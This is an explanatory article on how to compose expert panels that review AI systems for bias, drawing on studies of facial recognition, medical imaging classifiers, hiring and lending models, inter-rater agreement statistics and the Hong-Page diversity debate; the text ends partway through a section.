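# Composing Expert Panels for AI Fairness Review

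## What a fairness review panel does and how its members can differ

A fairness review panel examines an AI system's outputs, explanations or design for bias against groups of people. Technology companies and research teams have convened panels for systems that interpret medical images, answer health questions or hold conversations. Members have included doctors, epidemiologists, lawyers, education researchers, disabled people and ordinary consumers. The mix varies widely between panels and is sometimes unplanned. In *Interdisciplinary Expertise to Advance Equitable Explainable AI*, Bennett, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024) reported that members of a panel at Google had varied identities and life histories "by chance", since nobody had deliberately recruited for either. They suggested that later panels do so, and favoured members whose professional and lived experience overlaps as little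 as possible.

### Bias, and what tests leave for people to do

Bias, in this setting, is a systematic difference in how a system treats or portrays groups of people that puts some of them at a disadvantage. Often it takes the form of unequal error rates. A stark case appears in the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test of the software that UK police forces were using to compare a suspect's picture with stored custody photographs. The laboratory ran 3,914 searches for people who had no photograph in a database of about 180,000 images, so that any match was a mistake. With the software set to report faces above a similarity score of 0.8, it produced a false match in 0.04% of searches for White people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The figure for Black people conceals a wide split: 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women. (Black women are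 an example of an intersectional group, meaning people who share two or more identities at once.)

A system can also produce stereotyped output, which gives a false picture of a whole group without misidentifying anybody. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, found that women appear younger than men across occupations, although the US Census shows no systematic age difference between women and men in the workforce. ChatGPT generated nearly 40,000 résumés for the study. Walsh reports in a University of California summary that it made the women 1.6 years younger than the men, with less work experience, and rated older male applicants as more qualified.

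Statistical tests uncovered both of these problems, but a test covers only the groups its designers wrote into it. One thing a panel can add is to think of missing groups so that a test can include them. The police software test compared women with men, four age bands and three ethnic groups, so its results don't apply to, say, people with facial scars. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) audited the fictional workers that four language models invent for 41 occupations. It covered only two genders and four racial groups so that it could compare the workers with US labour statistics.

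Test results also leave choices open. At a stricter setting of 0.9, the police software made no false matches, but it found the right person in only 91.9% of the searches that had a correct match to find. The rate was 98% for Asian people, 91% for White people and 87% for Black people. The stricter setting removed the gap in false matches, which had been about 5.5 percentage points between the highest and lowest ethnic group, but created an 11-point gap in missed matches. Deciding which kind of error does more damage is a matter of judgement. *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) describes research by the company Fime and academic partners, which also found that no single fairness metric can reliably assess demographic bias in these systems. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reports that police forces made their own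 choice, successfully lobbying to use the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

Hiring software raises the same difficulty. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) audited fourteen language models as job screeners. It found that a 2023 OpenAI model favoured White candidates by 2.12 percentage points, a 2024 OpenAI model favoured Black candidates by 0.61 points, and a 2026 model showed no gap. The study counts a tilt in either direction as unfair, which is a defensible standard but still one that people had to choose.

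Panel members can also differ in what they know about how people use a system. The National Physical Laboratory tested only the algorithm, not the officers who check its matches. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) pointed to those same officers as the safeguard against bias. In November 2026 police inspectors reported that some investigators did not know a match was intelligence rather than evidence, and that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities (Bot Mutiny, *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests*, 2026, summarising a Guardian report). A panel member who had worked in a police station might have asked early on how officers used the matches.

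Smith-Loud, Smart and colleagues (2023) go further in *The Equitable AI Research Roundtable (EARR)*, arguing that the field's focus on measurement and technical fixes failed to capture the social causes of harm. This is a reasonable argument for adding people, but it would be a poor reason to drop the tests, since it is hard to see how any panel could have arrived at 9.9% by discussion.

### Four jobs for a panel

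Panels do several different jobs. An invented hiring tool, which ranks CVs and scores recorded video interviews, can illustrate them.

Suppose engineers discover that the tool marks applicants down for gaps in their employment. A panel that explains a model's findings suggests possible causes for such a pattern. The gaps may reflect illness, childcare, or a local factory closure. The members discuss the evidence together and list the possible causes, which someone else then has to test. Bennett and colleagues ran an interdisciplinary expert panel of this kind on medical imaging models.

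An advisory panel starts earlier and lasts longer. Product teams bring it plans, half-built features and known failures, and the members say who could be harmed. With the hiring tool, they might object to video interviews before anyone had written the code. The Equitable AI Research Roundtable, which began in 2019, holds monthly discussions of this kind between outside experts and teams at Google.

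A rater scores or labels outputs one at a time, usually without discussion. For instance, a rater might mark each of several hundred of the tool's rejection emails as acceptable or demeaning. An aggregation rule, such as a majority vote, then combines the separate judgements into one result. For *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (2024), physicians, health equity experts and consumers rated the answers of Med-PaLM 2, Google's medical language model.

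Members of a probing panel try to make the system fail, which practitioners call red teaming. They might submit a CV with and without a mention of a guide dog and compare the rankings. In the Microsoft project *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), disabled people and red-teaming specialists looked for harmful replies from language models.

The value of a single unusual member depends on the panel's job. Someone who knows something that nobody else knows can change the conclusion of a discussion, but will be outvoted if the panel just takes a majority vote.

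### Professional expertise, social identity and lived experience

Professional expertise is knowledge gained through training or work. Social identity is membership of a group defined by a characteristic such as ethnicity, gender, age, religion or disability. Lived experience is first-hand knowledge of a situation, such as using a wheelchair or being refused a loan because of a credit score.

Authors distinguish expertise, identity and experience in different ways. Bennett and colleagues count lived experience as a form of expertise, alongside academic training and practice, and treat social identity separately. *Diversity and Inclusion in Artificial Intelligence* (Zowghi and da Rimini, 2023) defines diversity by people's attributes, from race, sex and religion to criminal record and immigrant status. The last two arguably describe what has happened to a person as much as any group the person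 belongs to. Keeping expertise, identity and experience separate is still useful because a real candidate can have one without the others, as the following three invented candidates for a panel on the hiring tool show.

The lawyer has argued employment discrimination cases for fifteen years. He would notice that a neutral-looking rule, such as marking down career gaps, may be unlawful if it disadvantages one group more than others. He is not disabled, he found all his jobs through people he knew, and he has never sat in front of the tool's camera.

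The software engineer is Deaf. She builds ranking systems, so she knows to ask where the training data came from, and she would immediately see that a speech-scoring tool will disadvantage many Deaf applicants. But a former colleague hired her into her current job, and no such tool has ever rejected her.

The job seeker drives a forklift. The tool has rejected him nine times, once at eleven at night, four minutes after he applied. He knows that the application form has no box for his kind of work history and that the rejection email gives no phone number. He has no training in law or software and cannot say why the tool rejected him. He is 58, and a panel recruiter would miss this relevant part of his identity by asking only about ethnicity, gender and disability.

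The engineer has lived experience of deafness but not of automated rejection. A recruiter who wanted disability "on the panel" would choose her, and might wrongly assume that she also knew what rejection by the tool was like. A recruiter therefore has to specify which lived experience the panel needs. Nor could she answer for every Deaf applicant, since, as Kim and colleagues point out, two Deaf people may have very different access needs. Zowghi and da Rimini similarly warn against expecting diverse members of a development team to stand in for the groups a system affects, whose members hold a range of views.

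One person can combine all of this, such as a disabled lawyer whom the tool had rejected. She would be valuable to the panel but probably hard to find, and she would still have only her own history to draw on.

### Why composition matters, and what would show it

People who call for varied panels tend to give several reasons at once. It helps to separate these reasons because evidence for one may not support another.

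The most practical reason to vary a panel's membership is that a varied panel may find more problems. This could be tested by giving the same system to panels with different members and counting the problems each panel finds that later checks confirm. Confirmation matters because a panel that raises twice as many concerns may just be more worried. The existing evidence is weaker than such a test would provide. According to *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), the study for which Bennett and colleagues' panel did its work, mixed review found associations that technical or clinical experts alone would be unlikely to identify. This is plausible, but it is the organisers' own estimate, and Bennett and colleagues describe no second panel for comparison. They add that each of the panel's hypotheses still needs quantitative checks. In *Rethinking Holistic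 AI Development Through Social Diversity*, Leone, Taramasso and Siri argue more generally that social diversity is a condition of sound knowledge as well as an ethical ideal, based on theory and preliminary results from a single European project.

A panel's composition may also matter for judging what counts as harm. Some harms are matters of fact, such as software matching the wrong face, but it is harder to settle whether a reply to a wheelchair user is kind or pitying. The people who receive such replies have a good claim to decide. Researchers can test whether composition matters here by showing the same outputs to people inside and outside the affected group and checking whether ratings differ more between the two groups than within each one. Such a difference would show that the choice of raters changes the result, so whoever convenes the panel has to defend that choice, but it would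 not prove either side right.

A final view is that people affected by a system should have a say in it, whether or not they notice anything the engineers overlooked. Judging a panel by this standard requires evidence about power, not a count of problems found: who set the agenda, what the members could block, and what changed after they spoke. Smith-Loud and colleagues state that their roundtable was never meant to have a veto over product decisions. The disabled contributors to DisaBench did have an effective veto over which categories of harm the project would recognise, though blocking an entry in a research taxonomy is a smaller power than blocking a product. A panel can easily succeed by one of these standards and fail by another. For example, three outside experts might find every fault in the hiring tool without any rejected applicant having a say.

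### Measuring agreement

Studies of rating panels usually report inter-rater agreement, which is how far raters give the same item the same score beyond what chance would produce. For two raters who sort items into categories, the usual statistic is Cohen's kappa, the agreement they achieved above chance as a fraction of the most they could have achieved above chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

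where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement that chance alone would give. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

Suppose two raters each label the same 100 rejection emails as harmful or safe. Each marks 20 as harmful, but only 10 of these are the same emails, so they agree on 10 harmful emails and 70 safe ones, or 80%. Two people who each flagged a fifth of the emails at random would agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68% of them. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. If each rater had flagged half the emails, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6.

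Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of raters and works even when some ratings are missing. On an ordered scale, it can also count ratings that are close together as a smaller disagreement than ratings that are far apart. The intraclass correlation, which is used for numerical scores, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the items rather than from differences between raters or random error.

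A low value may mean that the raters were careless, that the instructions were vague, or that the raters understood the task and disagreed. The statistic alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations, which is awkward for anyone who recruits people for their differences. Leone and colleagues want more varied people in AI development and also require an alpha of at least 0.8 on bias labels. Kim and colleagues' four annotators, all with lived experience of disability, reached 0.63 when they rated how harmful a set of prompts was. Two annotators judged each of the models' replies, and they agreed 73% of the time, with an average kappa of 0.31. A strict 0.8 rule would exclude the harmfulness ratings. Kim and colleagues treat the disagreement as a finding because it clustered in categories such as pity and erasure (ignoring a disability where it is relevant), where they think disabled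 people's own norms are most contested.

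## Working out what the panel must cover

The people a panel needs depend on the system it will examine. A reviewer of a chest X-ray model has to know how hospitals take X-rays, and a reviewer of a loan model has to know how banks record income. Organisers can therefore start by listing what a reviewer would need to know about the system, and only then look for people. Bennett and colleagues worked in roughly this order when they set up their interdisciplinary expert panel at Google. They also published enough detail about the members for outsiders to check the panel against its own criteria.

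### The findings the panel had to explain

The panel's job was to interpret the output of StylEx, a Google method for finding which visual features influence the predictions of an image classifier (a model that sorts images into categories, such as "low haemoglobin" and "normal"). Some medical classifiers can do things no doctor can, such as telling a patient's self-reported race from a chest X-ray, and their developers often do not know how. Older tools highlight where in an image the important feature is, but they do not show whether its colour, size or shape matters.

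StylEx fills this gap by redrawing the images, as Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues explain in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*. Engineers train the classifier, then train an image generator to produce realistic copies of the original images that get the same predictions from the classifier. Software then changes one visual feature of a copy at a time and records which changes move the prediction most. This produces paired pictures, such as the same eye with thicker and thinner eyeliner, and the prediction for each. People still have to work out what has changed and why it would help the classifier.

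Lang and colleagues applied the method to eight prediction tasks, using chest X-rays, photographs of the retina and photographs of the front of the eye. Automatic filtering left 42 features, but the panel had time to discuss only 15. One expert for each kind of image had already picked these for being clear, distinct and physiologically plausible, so the panel's variety did not affect the selection. Checking plausibility is a reasonable way to remove badly drawn images, but it could also remove features that come from a camera or a social habit, which are the ones a mixed panel is supposed to catch.

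### Five criteria for choosing members

Bennett and colleagues looked for expertise in five areas: the type of dataset, the setting where staff collected the data, the domain where people might use the findings, design research in health or medical devices, and causal inference. The StylEx findings illustrate what each area contributes.

The type of dataset is the easiest criterion to apply. Chest X-rays call for a radiologist and eye photographs for an ophthalmologist.

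Knowledge of the setting is easier to overlook. One feature in the eye photographs was a pale ring around the cornea, which becomes more common with age. A thicker ring lowered the predicted chance of high blood sugar, even though the medical experts expected older patients to have poorer control of their diabetes. Researchers who had worked with the dataset helped to find a likely reason. The photographs came from a Los Angeles screening programme that refers patients with diabetic eye disease elsewhere, so the older patients who remained in it were relatively healthy. Plots of the data supported this explanation. An ophthalmologist unfamiliar with the programme could easily have missed it.

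The domain of use in this case was medical practice, so clinicians and health researchers qualified. Bennett and colleagues say that patient advocates and community members would also qualify under this criterion because of their experience navigating the healthcare system.

Design research covers how people use equipment and spaces. The chest X-ray model was more likely to label an image abnormal if it was overexposed. This may have little to do with lung disease, because hospital staff often X-ray very sick patients in bed with a portable machine, and the exposure of these images varies more. The panel included a user experience researcher who had studied patients, physicians and technical assistants in hospitals and clinics. This researcher was well placed to ask how staff had taken the X-rays.

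Causal inference is the study of when an association justifies a claim about cause. A common obstacle is a confounder, a third factor that affects both of the things that seem connected. For instance, the retina model associated wider veins with smoking, a link doctors already knew about. But smokers also have more cardiovascular disease, which can itself affect the veins, so a panel member trained in causal inference would ask how to separate the effects of smoking from those of the disease.

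Bennett and colleagues concluded from these criteria that the panel needed expertise in radiology, ophthalmology, human factors engineering (the design of equipment around its users) and social science. They also considered social work, industrial engineering, and the epidemiology of infectious and genetic disease, but judged them too specialised for this model. Leaving out social work looks questionable. They later illustrate the value of non-overlapping experience with an imagined researcher who has a background in social work and understands how public insurance covers medicines. Such a person might have had plenty to contribute, since the Los Angeles programme mainly served uninsured and low-income patients.

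### Four phases and four categories

The review had four phases:

1. Clinicians and AI researchers described each feature in plain language, such as "eyelid margins become paler", and connected it to any disease process they knew of.
2. The social scientists and the user experience researcher read these first explanations, added evidence for or against them, and wrote questions about the data, the statistics and the historical context.
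3. The whole panel discussed the questions and proposed reasons why the feature might be useful to the classifier.
4. The panel weighed the evidence, agreed on a summary and put the finding into one of four categories.

| Category | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Known association | Less visible blood vessels on the white of the eye, with low haemoglobin | Doctors already recognise this as a sign of anaemia |
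| Known association that may need more statistical work | Wider retinal veins, with smoking | Diabetes or cardiovascular disease may contribute |
| Novel association that needs investigation | More conspicuous bones on an X-ray, with Black race | Bone density varies, but nutrition or environment could be responsible |
| Strong likelihood of confounding or other bias | Overexposed X-rays, with an "abnormal" label | Sicker patients are more likely to have bedside X-rays |

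Written prompts guided the discussion and covered society and policy, the community, the organisation and the individual, with topics such as payment rules, trust in healthcare, appointment length and literacy. Organisers could also use prompts like these before recruiting. If no candidate could say much about a prompt, the panel is probably missing a member.

### Eyeliner and low haemoglobin

In the Los Angeles photographs, thicker and denser eyeliner raised the predicted chance that a patient had low haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Bennett and colleagues report that the clinicians first considered a biological explanation. Menstruation can lead to anaemia, and women are more likely to wear eyeliner, so the classifier could be using makeup as a clue.

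The social scientists and the user experience researcher then asked what else might be connected with both eyeliner and anaemia. They also asked whether the dataset was varied enough to support any general conclusion, and whether the association would hold for people with darker skin or people who wear metallic or lighter eyeliner. The panel suggested running the model on data split by sex, because if eyeliner still predicted low haemoglobin among women alone, sex could not be the whole explanation.

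Lang and colleagues' account of the same discussion makes the social scientists' contribution look smaller. They report that the medical expert had already recognised the makeup as a stand-in for sex rather than a biological sign of low haemoglobin. The classifier's behaviour fits this, since thicker eyeliner also raised its estimated probability that the patient was female. The questions about skin tone, eyeliner colour and age were useful refinements, but a clinician had already found the main confounder. In a Google blog post about the study, Lang and Cole-Lewis call the result "retrospectively obvious".

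The menstruation explanation also does not fit these patients well. Their median age was 57.8, so many of the women were probably past menopause. This is a good reason to include a panel member who knows the patients in the dataset, as well as members who know the disease.

### Upper lung volume and Black race

The chest X-ray model that predicted race used images from intensive care units at a Boston hospital, where patients had reported their own race on admission. The model was less likely to classify a patient as Black if the upper lungs looked large.

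A clinician on the panel pointed out that enlarged lungs are a sign of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term condition that restricts breathing and is more common among White people. This suggested that the model had picked up a real difference in disease. The panel changed its view after discussing social and structural causes. Black patients are less likely to be screened for COPD and diagnosed with it, so the recorded rates may be wrong. The members also noted that there are no known racial differences in lung volume, which tends to vary with behaviour and environment. They classified the finding as having a strong likelihood of confounding or bias.

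The point about diagnosis is a good objection to the clinician's evidence, because missed diagnoses distort the statistics on who has COPD. But it doesn't explain the finding, because the model was given only X-rays, and missed diagnoses don't change how lungs look on them. Differences in who reached intensive care could explain the images, and the panel did ask whether the association would hold if admissions, referrals, income and smoking were distributed differently.

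A finding about collarbones shows that a social explanation can also be wrong. The model was less likely to classify a patient as Black if the collarbones sat high in the image, as they often do in bedside X-rays. The panel had expected the opposite because Black patients in the United States have higher hospitalisation rates, which should mean more bedside X-rays. But in this dataset, the type of image that staff usually take at the bedside made up 75.9% of White patients' X-rays and 68.9% of Black patients'. Anyone with access to the data could have counted this, but somebody first had to know that collarbone height depends on how staff take the picture.

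### Checking the panel against its own standard

Bennett and colleagues preferred a panel whose members' expertise overlapped little. They list the expertise of all nine members, so readers can check how far the panel met that preference. The table counts how often the main fields appear.

| Expertise or experience | Members who list it |
|---|---|
| Healthcare clinic environments | 4 |
| Machine learning | 3 |
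| Causal inference | 3 |
| Ophthalmology | 2 |
| Epidemiology | 2 |
| Health equity | 2 |
| User experience design | 2 |
| Radiology | 1 |
| Imaging technology | 1 |
| Being a patient or community representative | 0 |

The members' fields overlap a fair amount. Two members list the same fields, machine learning and computer vision, and one ophthalmologist lists nothing that the other doesn't. The right six of the nine members would cover every field on the list, though a short list of fields is only a crude measure of overlap.

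Some overlap in expertise is useful because a second ophthalmologist, for example, can correct the first. But the panel had only one radiologist, even though its most sensitive findings, those about race, all came from chest X-rays.

All nine members worked at Google or through firms that supplied staff to it, and at least two had helped to develop the models under review. These ties raise a question about independence and also narrow the range of experience. The members may have known a lot about clinics in general, but nobody's entry mentions working in the Los Angeles programme or the Boston hospital. Nor is anyone listed as a patient or community member, though the paper's own criteria would have allowed it. Any of the nine may have been a patient, but nobody was chosen for that reason.

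Organisers can find patients to take part in this kind of work. *Data Fit for Health Equity* describes STANDING Together, a project that wrote recommendations on reporting the limits and biases of health datasets. Its working group included patients as well as computer scientists, clinicians, regulators and academics. A separate committee of patients and members of the public used their experience of health inequality to guide the project's scope. More than 350 people from 58 countries then voted on the recommendations over four rounds. The project doesn't show that patients would have improved the StylEx review, though, because writing recommendations is a different job from explaining a classifier.

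The panel's accidental mix of social identities is harder to check, because the authors describe the panel as diverse in race, ethnicity and gender but do not say which groups had a member. They write that, because of racism in healthcare, it would have been prudent to recruit people who identify as Black and have lived experience related to racism, "or some similar intersectional identity". This conclusion is sensible, since one of the eight models under review predicted Black race, and the organisers could have reached it from the list of prediction tasks before recruiting anyone.

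The authors also list factors to consider in the United States: skin colour, race, ethnicity, gender, sexual orientation, class, disability, religion, age, language, education, documentation (immigration papers) and insurance status. No panel of nine could represent every combination of these, so organisers have to choose the factors that matter for their system. Insurance status and language look important for a safety-net clinic in Los Angeles where most patients with recorded ethnicity were Hispanic. A review of the Indian hospitals that supplied some of the chest X-rays might need to add caste to the list.

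### What the case can show about composition

Bennett and colleagues had no comparison panel, so they cannot show what their panel's composition contributed. The closest evidence is a record of what different members thought before the group discussion. For example, Lang and colleagues report that a research scientist wondered whether posture explained the X-ray findings, while the medical expert thought of bone density and the socio-technical experts added nutrition and environmental exposure. Different experts clearly brought different ideas, but these examples were selected, and nobody counted how many ideas came from only one type of expert or how many turned out to be correct.

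The prompts may also have influenced which points the panel raised, because socio-technical researchers on the team wrote them specifically to draw attention to social and structural causes. A group of clinicians and engineers with the same prompts might have raised many of the same points. To separate the effect of the prompts from that of the panel's membership, researchers could give the same 15 features and prompts to a panel without social scientists. If that panel did about as well, writing good questions would be a much cheaper way to improve a review than changing the panel's members.

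Published uses or tests of the framework from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. *Generative AI in clinical (2020–2025)*, a review of medical applications, summarises the StylEx study and repeats its warning that social and cultural factors require interdisciplinary experts, but does not test the panel method. The five criteria seem a reasonable checklist, but there is not much evidence for them yet.

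### A coverage table for a loan model

The checklist can be adapted to systems outside medicine. Suppose a bank trains a model on its own past loans and uses it to approve, refuse and price new ones. The organisers of a review could begin with a blank table like this:

| Criterion | Question to ask of any system | Questions about this system | Who could answer them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of dataset | What do the records contain, and what is missing? | | |
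| Setting of collection | Who gathered the records, and from whom? | | |
| Domain of use | Who acts on the output, and who has to live with it? | | |
| Design research | How do people use the system in practice? | | |
| Causal inference | What else could explain a pattern? | | |

Research on credit models suggests what to put in the empty columns. *EARN Fairness* (2024) describes a tool that helps people without a background in AI examine a credit model. Its designers based their requirements on what loan officers need to see, including the applicants' attributes, the amount of missing data and the distribution of outcomes. A panel could ask for the same information before its first meeting.

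A credit model also affects more than who is approved. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) cites work showing that machine learning can expand credit overall while widening the gap in interest rates between racial groups. It also points out that a model can approve two groups at equal rates and still require refused applicants in one group to do much more to qualify. A panel that checked only approval rates would miss both problems. A credit model also has several kinds of user, and the paper's survey of earlier research distinguishes the needs of clients, loan officers and regulators.

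People without technical training can add questions to the review. According to *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026), experts who assess credit models commonly focus on age, gender and whether an applicant is a foreign worker. *I think this is fair* (2025) found that people without AI expertise also cared about features other than protected ones and wanted to define their own measures of fairness.

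Such studies may not include people who have been refused a loan. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, 12 participants had been approved for a loan, five had no experience of loans and one did not say. Some of the 12 may also have been refused a loan, but the study did not report refusal as a category.

The table below compares two invented panels. The first draft has a credit-risk analyst, a data scientist and a lawyer, probably the people a bank would think of first. The revised panel keeps the analyst and the lawyer and adds a loan officer, a user researcher, an economist trained in causal inference, and a courier with irregular pay whom the bank has refused. The data scientist can still attend to explain the model but is no longer a member.

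| Criterion | Question about the loan model | First draft | Revised panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of dataset | What do the entries in a credit file mean, and which are often missing? | Analyst, data scientist | Analyst |
| Setting of collection | Whose repayment record is unknown because the bank refused them? | Analyst | Analyst, loan officer |
| Setting of collection | How did branch staff record irregular income? | Nobody | Loan officer |
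| Domain of use | When do staff override the model? | Nobody | Loan officer |
| Domain of use | Would a gap in approvals or interest rates be unlawful? | Lawyer | Lawyer |
| Domain of use | What would a refused applicant have to change, and is that realistic? | Nobody | Courier |
| Domain of use | Does the form have room for someone whose pay changes every week? | Nobody | Courier |
| Domain of use | What happens to applicants whose credit history is in another country? | Nobody | Nobody |
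| Design research | Where do applicants misread the form or give up? | Nobody | User researcher |
| Causal inference | Does postcode stand in for income or ethnicity? | Nobody | Economist |

Coverage is the share of these questions that at least one member can answer. It rises from three out of ten to nine out of ten, while the number of seats only doubles. The organisers can now see which question is still uncovered, so they can recruit a recent migrant who has applied for credit, or at least record that nobody on the panel could answer it. However, the score is reliable only if the list is complete. If nobody had thought of foreign credit histories, the list would have had nine questions and the revised panel would have scored 100%. It is therefore worth showing the draft list to a few loan officers and refused applicants before recruitment begins.

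## Choosing professional expertise that does not overlap

Comparing two panels for the loan model was easy because the table had only ten questions. Choosing among twenty candidates for six seats is harder, since nearly everyone can answer something and the most impressive candidates often know the same things. Organisers can record which questions each candidate could answer, then look for the group of six that covers the most. Part of the case for this method comes from a simulation that mathematicians and philosophers have argued about for two decades. There is less evidence from actual reviews of AI systems, but two studies of expert raters show how much can depend on who the experts are.

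### Measuring overlap and coverage

Suppose the organisers of a panel on the hiring tool have eight questions and five candidates.

| Question | A: lawyer | B: compliance officer | C: psychologist | D: employment adviser | E: user researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. When is a neutral rule unlawful? | ✓ | ✓ | | | |
| 2. Which records must an employer keep? | ✓ | ✓ | | | |
| 3. Which adjustments can disabled applicants request? | ✓ | | | ✓ | |
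| 4. How do recruiters use the scores? | | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| 5. Do interview scores predict performance at work? | | | ✓ | | |
| 6. Do the interview questions suit people from other cultures? | | | ✓ | | |
| 7. Where do applicants give up on the form? | | | | ✓ | ✓ |
| 8. Does the video interview work on an old phone? | | | | | ✓ |

The Jaccard index measures how far two people's knowledge overlaps. It is the number of questions that both can answer, divided by the number that at least one of them can answer:

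$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The lawyer and the compliance officer can both answer questions 1 and 2, and together they cover questions 1 to 4, so their overlap is 2/4, or 0.5. The lawyer and the psychologist have no questions in common, so their overlap is 0. Two people with identical lists have an overlap of 1, as would the two members of the Google panel who both listed machine learning and computer vision.

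A low index helps avoid near-duplicates, but coverage is the better guide. Two candidates who can each answer one different question have an overlap of zero but leave six of the eight questions uncovered. The lawyer, the compliance officer and the psychologist can each answer three questions and the other candidates only two, but a three-seat panel of those three would cover only six questions. Replacing the compliance officer with the user researcher would cover all eight.

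### Choosing one member at a time

Greedy selection is a simple way to find a good group. The organisers first choose the candidate who can answer the most questions, then keep adding whoever can answer the most remaining questions. In the example, three candidates tie for the first seat. If the lawyer gets it, the psychologist can answer three of the remaining questions, the user researcher two, and the others one each, so the psychologist takes the second seat. The user researcher then takes the third and answers the last two questions.

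The method can also go wrong. If the organisers had broken the first tie in favour of the compliance officer, they could not have covered more than seven questions with three people. But mathematicians have known since the 1970s that there is a limit to how badly greedy selection can do. Suppose the best possible panel of $k$ people covers some number of questions. Whatever the greedy panel still lacks by comparison, the $k$ members of the best panel could supply between them, so at least one of them could supply $1/k$ of it. Each greedy choice therefore closes at least $1/k$ of the remaining gap, and after $k$ choices the panel covers at least this share of what the best panel covers:

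$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)^k$$

For three seats the guarantee is about 70%, and it never falls below about 63% for any number of seats. It is relative only to other panels drawn from the same pool of candidates. If nobody in the pool has tested a video interview on an old phone, no selection method will cover question 8.

For most panels, a computer can improve on the guarantee of greedy selection by checking every possible panel. There are 38,760 ways to choose six people from twenty, and a laptop can check them all in moments. However, organisers can do greedy selection by hand and explain each choice. Its guarantee also holds when they give more weight to the questions that matter more.

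The ticks in the table are probably a bigger source of error than the selection method. They are often based on candidates' own claims, and a beginner gets the same tick as a specialist.

### Hong and Page's problem solvers

The theory behind recruiting for difference draws heavily on Hong and Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). Their result, often shortened to "diversity trumps ability", is that a random group of problem solvers can beat a group of the best individual solvers. Supporters of diversity programmes have cited it widely, including in a brief to the US Supreme Court.

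The main evidence is a computer simulation. The problem is a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random height, and higher points represent better answers. A problem solver is a list of three step lengths, such as 3, 7 and 12. From any starting point, this solver checks the point 3 places ahead and moves there if it is higher. It then does the same with 7 and 12, and repeats the cycle until none of the three steps leads to a higher point. In a group, each solver starts where the previous one stopped, and the group stops when no member can find a higher point.

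In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated the experiment on 1,000 rings with heights from 1 to 100. A group of the nine best individual solvers reached an average height of 92.53, while a group of nine random solvers reached 94.82. The random group did better on 97.6% of the rings.

The best solvers lose because they are so alike. On one ring, for example, steps 4 and 12 appeared in all nine of the best lists, so when one of these solvers got stuck, the others could add little. Likewise, the compliance officer can seldom help where the lawyer has run out of ideas.

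### Thompson's critique and the replies

Hong and Page also offered a theorem to explain the simulation, and Page later wrote that the claim was true "just as 1 + 1 = 2 is true". In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem was false as stated and trivial once corrected.

The theorem assumes that every solver sometimes fails, that some solver in the pool can always improve on an answer short of the best, and that extra copies of a solver add nothing. Thompson illustrates the theorem with a pool of six solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws will almost certainly pick every solver at least once, and all six together always find the best answer. Throwing the die 10,000 times and keeping the fifty best solvers produces fifty copies of the same solver, which do no better than one copy. The random group does better only because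 it contains every solver. Thompson concludes that the theorem does not apply to hiring, since no employer can hire fifty copies of an applicant.

Thompson also disputed Hong and Page's explanation of their simulation. They had measured diversity by comparing lists position by position, so that 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 count as completely different. Thompson built groups with the highest possible diversity on this measure, and they did worse than the median of 200 random groups. In her view, the simulation demonstrated the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists already knew.

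Grim and colleagues accept that the theorem needed an extra condition, but they treat the simulation as the main evidence and reject Thompson's explanation of it. The lists 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 contain the same steps in a different order, so a group can score highly on Hong and Page's measure without having many different steps to try. When Grim and colleagues built groups to include as many different steps as possible, they significantly outperformed the random groups. This is probably the most useful result of the dispute for anyone composing a panel, because it suggests that random groups did well by happening to cover more possibilities, and that deliberately choosing for coverage works better.

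The same researchers also found conditions in which groups of the best individuals outperform random groups. When heights are random, a solver that does well on one ring has no advantage on the next, so the "best" solvers are just lucky. Real expertise carries over to new problems, so the researchers smoothed the rings to give neighbouring points similar heights, and skill began to carry over. Beyond a fairly low level of smoothing, the nine best solvers beat nine random ones, though only narrowly (0.760 against 0.756 at one setting). Random groups regained their lead when solvers could draw on a wider range of steps. Smaller groups favoured the best performers, which matters because many panels have fewer than nine members.

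Other work is more sceptical. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) adopts assumptions it considers fairer to ability and derives a theorem in which ability beats diversity. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicates the simulations and concludes that they provide no reliable evidence of when diversity outperforms ability.

In the simulation, all the solvers can also tell which of two points is higher, so they never reject a good answer from another member. On any real fairness panel, though, the psychologist might have the right explanation for a pattern in the interview scores and still fail to convince the lawyer. The theory is therefore a decent reason to avoid near-duplicates, but organisers cannot use it to decide how much ability to give up for variety. Research on real teams addresses that tradeoff more directly.

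### When different errors cancel out

A second argument for variety applies to panels that score outputs. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* cites earlier research in which diversity mattered more than individual ability for estimating a number, but ability mattered more for difficult technical problems. In *Making the Difference*, Page also argues that people with varied tools can make better predictions than people of high ability.

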